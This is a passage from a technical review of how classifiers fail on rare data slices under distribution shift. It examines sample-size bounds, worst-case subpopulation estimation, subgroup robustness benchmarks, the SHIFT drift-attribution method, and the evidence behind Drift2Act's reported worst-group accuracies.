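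Much of the margin comes from the choice of formula. Drift2Act uses Hoeffding's inequality, which works for any loss between 0 and 1, and adds an allowance for deciding during a check whether to request more labels. For right-or-wrong answers and a sample size fixed in advance, an exact binomial calculation gives a much tighter bound. A model with an error rate of 0.20 gets 14 out of 14 right only 4.4% of the time, so 14 correct answers out of 14 are enough for a single check at the 5% level. With the correction for step 1,074, the binomial calculation requires 79 correct answers, compared with 373 under Drift2Act's formula.

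The difference is just as large for a model that makes some errors. If the model gets 10% of the labelled examples wrong, the main formula requires about 850 labels even without the correction over time, while the exact calculation requires about 50 for a single check.

A valid bound on overall risk only loosely limits the error rate on a minority slice. If the model gets 10% of the other inputs wrong, its error rate on a 15% slice can rise to nearly 77% before the overall rate exceeds 20%. Lamaakal and colleagues note that the system could sample within each slice to get separate guarantees, but they leave this to future work.

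For a slice of 154 examples, labelling all of them may be the best solution. This gives the slice's exact error rate in that window and requires fewer labels than the 173 given by the main formula. Some uncertainty remains about future patients. If the model gets 10% of the 154 wrong, the estimate of its long-run error rate has a standard error of 2.4 percentage points.

### The worst case over all subpopulations

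Instead of testing a list of slices, one can calculate the worst average loss over every group above a minimum size. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, define these groups using a set of attributes Z, such as age and race. A group with distribution Q qualifies if the population P is a mixture

P = aQ + (1 − a)Q′, with a ≥ α,

where Q′ describes everyone else and α is the minimum share.

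Let μ(Z) be the model's average loss for people with attributes Z. The worst case is the average of μ(Z) over the share α of the population where μ(Z) is highest. Nobody has to list the groups, so this definition includes combinations such as older patients of one race.

In the running example after the shift, the error rate is 30% in the 15% slice and 10% elsewhere. If Z records only whether an example is in the slice, the worst-case error rate for α = 15% is 30%. For α = 30%, the worst group consists of the slice and an equal number of other examples, so its error rate is 20%. For α = 100%, the group includes every example, so its error rate is the overall rate of 13%.

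A user can also start from the highest acceptable error rate and find the smallest share of the data that keeps groups within it. If the limit is 20%, that share is 30% here, because every group with at least 30% of the data meets the limit but some smaller groups don't.

Nobody observes μ(Z), only whether each prediction was right. Grouping the worst 13% of individual results would make the model appear to fail completely on that group, because all of them would be errors. Li and colleagues therefore train a second model to predict the loss from Z and use its predictions to choose the worst group. They then correct the estimate with actual losses from examples the second model didn't train on. This keeps the same chance errors from both influencing which group is chosen and raising its estimated loss.

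Estimates still become less reliable as α shrinks. Li and colleagues prove an error bound proportional to 1/α, so reducing α from 20% to 5% quadruples the bound. The typical error would only about double, because it depends on the number of examples in the worst group and grows roughly as 1/√α.

Li and colleagues tried the method on models that predict the right dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, using data on 4,788 patients. They suggested choosing α from the smallest group that the user wants to protect. To protect patients aged 50 or over of each race, this gave an α of 5%, or about 240 patients. At that size, the worst-case loss was as much as six times the average. A simple linear model did about as well as more complicated ones, so switching to a more complicated model would not have solved the problem.

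The method can only find groups that differ in Z. If Z doesn't contain or predict whether a patient has a pacemaker, the second model can't find a failure on pacemaker patients. It may also miss a rare group that Z does record, because it has few examples to learn from. The estimated worst case would then be too optimistic.

### Ways to gain power, and their costs

The most direct remedy is to give the slice a larger share of the labels. Of 64 labels drawn at random, only about 10 fall in a 15% slice, and the standard error of its accuracy is 9.7 points when the model is 90% accurate. Giving the slice half of the labels reduces this to 5.3 points. But the standard error of overall accuracy rises from 3.8 to 4.6 points, and the researcher has to weight the results for the slice and the rest by their true shares of the data. The researcher also has to know which examples belong to the slice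 before labelling them, and covering 20 separate slices with 32 labels each would take 640 labels.

Longer windows contain more slice examples but react more slowly. A window of 1,024 inputs holds about 154 examples from the 15% slice. Once it has filled with new data, it has 83% power to detect a lasting 10-point fall, compared with 47% for a window of 256. But if accuracy in the slice suddenly falls by 20 points, the short window contains only new data after 256 more inputs and has 88% power. At that point, three quarters of the long window still predates the change, so the measured fall averages 5 points and the power is about 36%. A monitor could use both windows, with a stricter threshold to allow for the extra test.

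Pooling related groups makes a failure easier to detect if the groups change together. Suppose three small clinics each supply 5% of the data. Testing one alone gives 53% power to detect a 20-point fall in accuracy. If all three installed the same new scanner and accuracy fell by 20 points in each, pooling them raises the power to 88%. If only one clinic installed the scanner and had that fall, the pooled accuracy falls by less than 7 points and the power is about 27%.

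A milder form of pooling, called shrinkage, moves each group's estimate towards the average, with the largest shifts for small groups. Adu Bonsu uses it as a secondary method. Suppose a model's true accuracy varies between slices with a standard deviation of 5 points around an average of 90%. If its measured accuracy on a slice of 13 examples is 70%, shrinkage gives an estimate of about 85%. This protects against mistaking a low score caused by chance for poor performance, but it makes a real 20-point fall look like a 5-point fall. Shrinkage is therefore safer for ranking slices under normal conditions than for detecting a sudden failure in one of them.

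Researchers can also generate artificial test examples. In *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?*, van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues (2023) trained a generator on an entire test set of tabular data and used it to create extra examples of small subgroups. The generator can learn from the majority how attributes such as age and income relate, and apply this to a group with few members. In their experiments, this gave more accurate estimates of a model's performance on small subgroups than the real test data alone. They also trained several generators and used the disagreement between them to estimate the uncertainty.

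A generator may produce minority examples that resemble the majority in exactly the respect where the two groups differ. All the generators could share this error, and their agreement would then make the estimate look more certain than it is. After a real shift inside one slice, a generator trained on older data would also keep producing examples that reflect the slice before the shift, unless someone specified what had changed.

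For groups that remain too small, *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends recording the result as unresolved and looking for other kinds of evidence, such as which features the model uses. If a clinic supplies only five images per window, checking how its new scanner alters a few test images may reveal a problem long before the clinic's accuracy figures do.

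## Evidence that models fail on rare slices under shift

The statement that models fail on rare slices under shift combines three claims: a model is less accurate on a rare slice before any shift, a shift lowers accuracy on the slice it affects, and the same shift lowers accuracy more on a rare slice than on a common one.

If accuracy falls from 80% to 65% on a rare slice and from 90% to 75% on a common one, the first two claims are true and the third is false, because both slices lost 15 points. A study that reported only the 65% would support none of the claims, since it wouldn't show the rare slice's accuracy before the shift or any results for the common slice.

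### Weak groups before any shift

Most of the evidence concerns weaknesses that models already have on some groups, rather than damage from new conditions such as a different scanner or blurred images. In 2023, Yang and colleagues trained over 10,000 models to compare 20 training algorithms on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records. In most of these datasets, the groups' shares differ between training and test data, but the examples within each group are of the same kind in both, so worst-group accuracy there measures an existing weakness.

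The table covers the nine datasets whose smallest group is recorded and non-empty. Standard training minimises the average loss. DFR keeps the network's embeddings and retrains only the last layer on balanced data.

| Dataset | Smallest group's share of training data | Worst-group accuracy, standard training | Worst-group accuracy, DFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CXRMultisite (X-rays) | 0.2% | 50.1% | 60.8% |
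| CheXpert (X-rays) | 0.3% | 41.7% | 75.8% |
| CivilComments | 0.7% | 63.2% | 64.4% |
| MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | 0.7% | 66.4% | 63.8% |
| CelebA | 0.9% | 57.6% | 73.7% |
| Waterbirds | 1.2% | 69.1% | 89.0% |
| MIMIC-CXR (X-rays) | 2.6% | 68.6% | 67.1% |
| MIMICNotes (clinical notes) | 4.2% | 80.4% | 80.2% |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 8.6% | 82.1% | 81.4% |

With standard training, worst-group accuracy tends to be lower on datasets whose smallest group is smaller, with a rank correlation of about 0.9 across nine datasets. But the datasets cover very different tasks, and the group with the lowest accuracy is not necessarily the smallest.

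Rebalancing is better evidence that rarity matters, because it changes how much each class counts in training without making any image easier to classify. When Yang and colleagues rebalanced only the training of the last layer, worst-group accuracy rose by an average of 11.9 points on datasets where the main problem was rare classes, and by 8.1 points where it was a misleading correlation, as in Waterbirds. A waterbird on land is rare, but it also contradicts a pattern that holds for most of the training images, so its rarity is only part of the problem.

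Where the main problem was a rare attribute, the same change gained nothing, and rebalancing the data used to train the embeddings gained only 1.1 points. Perhaps those groups were difficult for other reasons, or perhaps giving a few examples more weight can't replace having more examples.

Yang and colleagues found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision, meaning that a larger share of their predictions for some class were wrong. For example, a model that labels more X-rays abnormal will catch more of the abnormal ones but also raise more false alarms.

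Some of the weakness comes from how developers choose the final version of a model. On six of the datasets, the version with the best overall accuracy had a worst-group accuracy that was, on average, 15.0 points below the best available. Choosing by worst-class accuracy reduced this gap to 1.8 points and required no group labels.

*Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (2025) partly revises the 2023 conclusion that no algorithm helped much with rare or unseen attributes. To, Wilson and colleagues used nine of the same datasets. They trained a network in the usual way, froze its embeddings, and replaced the last layer with many small classifiers. Each classifier predicts the class whose representative point is nearest, and training penalizes similarity between different classifiers' points. The method often beat the previous best worst-group accuracy, including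 on datasets with rare or unseen attributes. This suggests that ordinary embeddings often contain the information needed to classify a model's weak groups, even if the usual last layer doesn't use it.

The levels in the table may also be out of date. Yang and colleagues found that pretraining on larger and more varied image collections consistently raised worst-group accuracy, and newer models usually have much more pretraining.

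Researchers are now testing newer kinds of model in a similar way. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) adapts TabPFN, a pretrained model for tables, and evaluates it on six datasets. The income dataset includes three tests within US states and three transfers between states. Comparing each group's accuracy within a state and after a transfer could test the third claim, but the study's two accuracy measures are an average over groups and an average of the lowest scores, which can't show whether small groups lost more accuracy than large ones.

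### Rare slices that did well

The September 2026 study by Alblas and colleagues includes several small slices on which a classifier did well. They clustered photographs of dogs and of military vehicles by their surroundings, then measured the classifier's accuracy in each cluster. The table gives some of the results.

| Cluster | Images | Share of test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs, blurred pictures with cluttered backgrounds | 14 | 1.6% | 71% |
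| Dogs in snow | 35 | 3.9% | 94% |
| Several dogs together | 37 | 4.2% | 86% |
| Dogs on grass | 53 | 6.0% | 96% |
| Vehicles, snow and motion blur | 15 | 5.2% | 100% |
| Vehicles, snow | 26 | 9.0% | 100% |
| Vehicles, low-quality video | 57 | 19.7% | 44% |

The dog classifier was 90% accurate overall. Its images formed nine clusters, each with less than 9% of the test set, and accuracy in eight of them was between 86% and 96%. The exception was the cluster of 14 blurred pictures, where the low accuracy may be due to chance. A model with 90% accuracy would get at least four of 14 images wrong about 4% of the time. With nine clusters of that size, at least one would have that many errors about a third of the time.

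Among the vehicles, accuracy was perfect on the two smallest clusters and worst on one of the largest. That large cluster came almost entirely from a single video with poor picture quality, which explains its low accuracy better than its size does. The perfect scores are weaker evidence than they seem because all the vehicle images are frames from three videos, and 15 frames might show the same few vehicles. The vehicle classifier also was not trained on this dataset, so a cluster's share of the test images is not a reliable measure of how rare such images were in the classifier's training data.

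### Shifts that lower accuracy inside a slice

Alblas and colleagues also applied one of five changes, such as motion blur, artificial snow or black bars, to every dog photograph in the test set, each at a random strength. Accuracy fell from 90% to 38%. But some changes black out part of the picture, so a person might also have failed to recognise some of the dogs.

This is strong evidence that image changes can greatly reduce model performance, but it doesn't show whether performance fell more on small slices. The researchers clustered the altered images again instead of keeping the original cluster assignments, so we can't compare the drop for dogs in snow with the drop for dogs on grass.

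In the CelebA test described earlier, Giobergia and de Alfaro confined the change to a minority slice by blurring 7.5% of the photographs. Accuracy on those photographs changed by 62 points, which supports the second claim for a severe blur.

Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, tested a less artificial shift. They split standard datasets so that the minority group's training images differed systematically from its test images, without adding noise or blur. They report that existing methods for protecting weak groups consistently failed under these conditions.

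One of these methods, Group DRO, trains a model to minimise the loss of whichever group currently has the highest. This protects the model if the groups' shares change, but it assumes that each group's training examples represent the group well. A handful of examples may not. Jo and colleagues therefore train against possible changes within each group too. The method allows the embeddings of group g to move by up to

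ε / √n_g,

where n_g is the number of training examples in the group and ε sets the overall amount of caution. In the usual Waterbirds training set, the smallest group has 56 images and the largest has 3,498, so the smallest gets an allowance about 7.9 times as large.

The formula reflects a good reason to expect the third claim to hold. A training set with only 56 images of a group covers less of its natural variety, so a modest change is more likely to produce images unlike those the model was trained on. But an experiment that shifts only the minority group tests the second claim, not the third. To test the third, researchers would also have to shift a majority group by the same amount.

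### Finding the groups that decay

Singh and colleagues start with a shift that has already happened and look for the groups it hurt most. Their procedure, SHIFT, compares data from a source, such as the hospital that trained a model, with data from a target, such as the hospital that now uses it. It works as follows:

1. The user chooses the smallest group worth considering and the smallest rise in error worth worrying about. In the real-data tests, the minimum group was 5% of the data.
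2. The procedure splits both datasets into two parts. On the first part, it trains models to estimate the classifier's error for each kind of input in the source and in the target, and how much more common each kind of input has become.
3. It uses these estimates to propose a group that concept drift has hurt, and another that covariate shift has hurt. For concept drift, the group contains every input whose estimated error rises by more than the chosen amount.
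4. On the second part of the data, it tests whether the error in the proposed group really did rise by more than that amount.
5. If it did, the procedure looks for an explanation. For each set of variables, such as income and employment, it tests whether a change in those variables alone could account for the damage in every sufficiently large group.

Splitting the data avoids the selection bias described earlier. In the fifth step, SHIFT keeps any explanation that the test fails to reject, so with a small dataset it can keep many explanations only because there is too little evidence against them.

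In a simulation, Singh and colleagues introduced concept drift in a group that made up 7.8% of the data, which lowered overall accuracy by only 0.5 points. SHIFT detected the problem in 56% of runs, compared with 26% and 6% for two standard tests that compare distributions. It was less successful at identifying who was affected. The groups it proposed matched the true one with a reported accuracy of 73.7%. If that figure is the share of examples placed correctly, assigning nobody to the group would have scored higher, at about 92%.

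The first real-data case was a model that predicts whether people have public health insurance. Singh and colleagues trained it on census data from Nebraska and applied it to Louisiana, where its accuracy was 13.7 points lower. Public insurance was also much more common in Louisiana (40.4% of people, compared with 19.9% in Nebraska). SHIFT found a group hurt by concept drift, which included unemployed people, and the model's accuracy on this group fell by 19.4 points. But the group made up 50.6% of the Louisiana data. If its share was the same in Nebraska, accuracy for everyone else fell by about 8 points.

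The researchers then compared two repairs. Retraining the model for everyone raised its AUC in Louisiana from 0.692 to 0.730. Updating it only for the affected group, using demographic variables, raised it to 0.748. The broad repair also seemed to harm another group, whose AUC was 0.418 after the broad repair and 0.664 after the narrow one. Those two estimates had wide, overlapping intervals, so the harm is uncertain.

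The second case was a model that predicts whether heart failure patients will return to hospital within 30 days. Its accuracy fell by 6.1 points when the researchers moved it from an academic hospital to a safety-net hospital, which treats patients regardless of their ability to pay. SHIFT found a group hurt by covariate shift that made up 41.8% of the new hospital's patients, and accuracy for this group fell by 15.4 points. If the group's share was similar in the first hospital, average accuracy for the other patients hardly changed.

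SHIFT identified the number of emergency department visits as the main explanation for both types of drift. The researchers checked how the data had been prepared and found that the two hospitals had extracted this number differently. After they corrected it, the loss from covariate shift was no longer significant, so the apparent difference between patients was at least partly a data error.

A toxicity classifier was only 1.3 points less accurate on online comments that mentioned women than on other comments, but SHIFT found evidence that accuracy was more than 5 points lower in some group that made up at least 5% of the comments. The affected comments were more likely to discuss politics, race and identity.

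These cases support the second claim. They don't show that rare groups suffer most, because the two groups with a stated size contained about half of the data. They also don't show that rare groups were safe, because SHIFT excludes groups below the user's minimum size and has less power to detect damage in small groups.

### What Drift2Act's accuracies measure

Lamaakal and colleagues report the lowest worst-group accuracy that each response to drift allowed. The table compares Drift2Act's full controller with three simpler methods.

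| Response to drift | Camelyon17 | DomainNet | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise alarms only | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.68 |
| Hand uncertain inputs to a fallback | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| Adapt to unlabelled inputs all the time | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| Full controller | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.82 |

The full controller did 10 to 14 points better than alarms alone, with stated uncertainties of only one or two points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Another test, on Amazon reviews, gave a similar result, 0.82 compared with 0.73.

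None of the three claims follows from these numbers. Lamaakal and colleagues don't say which groups they used or how accurate the model was on each before the drift, so a score of 0.71 could come from a group on which the model always did poorly. They also don't separate subgroup drift from other kinds.

In the second row, the system hands over uncertain inputs but the model doesn't change. Worst-group accuracy was still 3 to 4 points higher in all three streams, probably because the score leaves out those inputs. The full controller also hands over inputs, so part of its improvement may come from answering fewer difficult cases.

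Lamaakal and colleagues separate the types of drift when they estimate how much each response helps. They ran artificial episodes with and without each response and compared the overall error rates 150 steps later. A score of 1.0 means that the response lowered the overall error rate by 10 percentage points.

| Type of drift | Recalibrate | Adapt to unlabelled inputs | Request labels | Retrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
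| None | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Covariate | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.85 |
| Concept | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 1.05 |
| Subgroup | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.85 | 0.95 |

Adapting to unlabelled inputs scores half as much under subgroup drift as under covariate drift, while requesting labels scores more than three times as much. Handling a local shift therefore seems to require labels. When only a small slice has changed, most unlabelled inputs still look normal, but labels can show that the model is getting the slice wrong.

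But the scores use the error rate over all inputs, not just the shifted ones. Under covariate drift, adaptation lowers the error rate by 7 points when every input has shifted. Under subgroup drift, it lowers the overall rate by 3.5 points. If all of that improvement came from a 15% slice, the error rate inside the slice fell by about 23 points. Adaptation could therefore have helped the shifted inputs more under subgroup drift, despite the lower score.

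The score for requesting labels is harder to explain. An overall reduction of 8.5 points would mean a reduction of about 57 points inside a 15% slice. Requesting labels doesn't change any predictions, so the improvement must come from what the system does once the labels arrive, which takes 50 of the 150 steps. It is also unclear why labels would help so much less under covariate drift, which resembles the main version of subgroup drift but affects more inputs.

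The scores for recalibration suggest that the table doesn't purely measure corrected predictions. Drift2Act recalibrates by dividing the model's scores for all classes by the same number, which changes its confidence but never its top choice. Recalibration therefore can't lower the error rate unless the calculation leaves out the inputs that the system hands over. Lamaakal and colleagues say they set some entries to small positive values to reflect indirect benefits. Most actions helped more under subgroup drift than without drift, so the table offers some evidence that the drift did harm, but it doesn't measure that harm.

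### Whether rarity makes a shift worse

There is almost no direct evidence for the third claim, because none of these studies applies the same shift to a rare slice and a common one and reports how much performance falls on each. *FairSAM* (2025), a paper on training fair classifiers for corrupted images, notes that few methods address fairness and image corruption together. Most work on robustness studies adversarial attacks, which are changes designed to fool a model. The paper cites evidence that some demographic groups are more vulnerable to these attacks. That makes the third claim more plausible for ordinary blur or noise, although an attacker chooses the most damaging change for each image, while blur or noise from a faulty camera isn't chosen to cause errors.

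Even a direct comparison could mislead, because a slice that starts with lower accuracy may lose more accuracy for that reason alone. Suppose every image has a margin, the amount by which the correct label's score exceeds the highest score of any wrong label. The margins in each slice follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and a blur lowers every margin by 0.5. A slice with 90% accuracy then falls to 78%, while a slice with 70% accuracy falls to 51%. The weaker slice loses 19 points and the stronger one loses 12, although the blur lowered every margin by the same amount.

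The comparison reverses if we look at the relative increase in errors. The error rate more than doubles in the stronger slice, from 10% to 22%, but rises by about 63% in the weaker one, from 30% to 49%. A study should therefore report accuracy before and after the shift for both slices and, if possible, compare slices that start with the same accuracy.

Difficulty is the most serious alternative to rarity as an explanation for these failures. ResNet-50's accuracy ranges from 16% to 100% across ImageNet classes, and rarity can't explain that range because the classes are roughly equal in size. Better evidence for rarity comes from studies that change how common a class is, or how much it counts in training, while keeping the images the same. Yang and colleagues did this by rebalancing, and the earlier study of private training did it by making cars under-represented. Neither study applied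 a shift to the images afterwards.

Groups can also differ in ways unrelated to their size. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) distinguishes several such differences, such as a disease being more common in one group or looking different there. If a disease is more common in one group, accuracy can differ even between groups of the same size, as in the earlier example of a model that labels everyone healthy.

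Wrong labels can make a model look weaker on a slice than it is, and can hide part of a real fall in accuracy. If 10% of a slice's yes-or-no labels are wrong at random, a perfect model will score only 90%. If the model's true accuracy then falls by 20 points, its measured accuracy will fall by only 16 points on average. Label errors could therefore explain a low score before a shift, but random errors at a constant rate would make a small slice look less sensitive to the shift than it is.

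Severity is easier to rule out because the researcher controls it, although Drift2Act's Camelyon17 episodes don't hold it constant. Even the same severity setting can affect slices differently. A blur of fixed width can erase a small, distant dog but barely affect a close-up, so it removes more of the information the model needs from a slice with more distant dogs.
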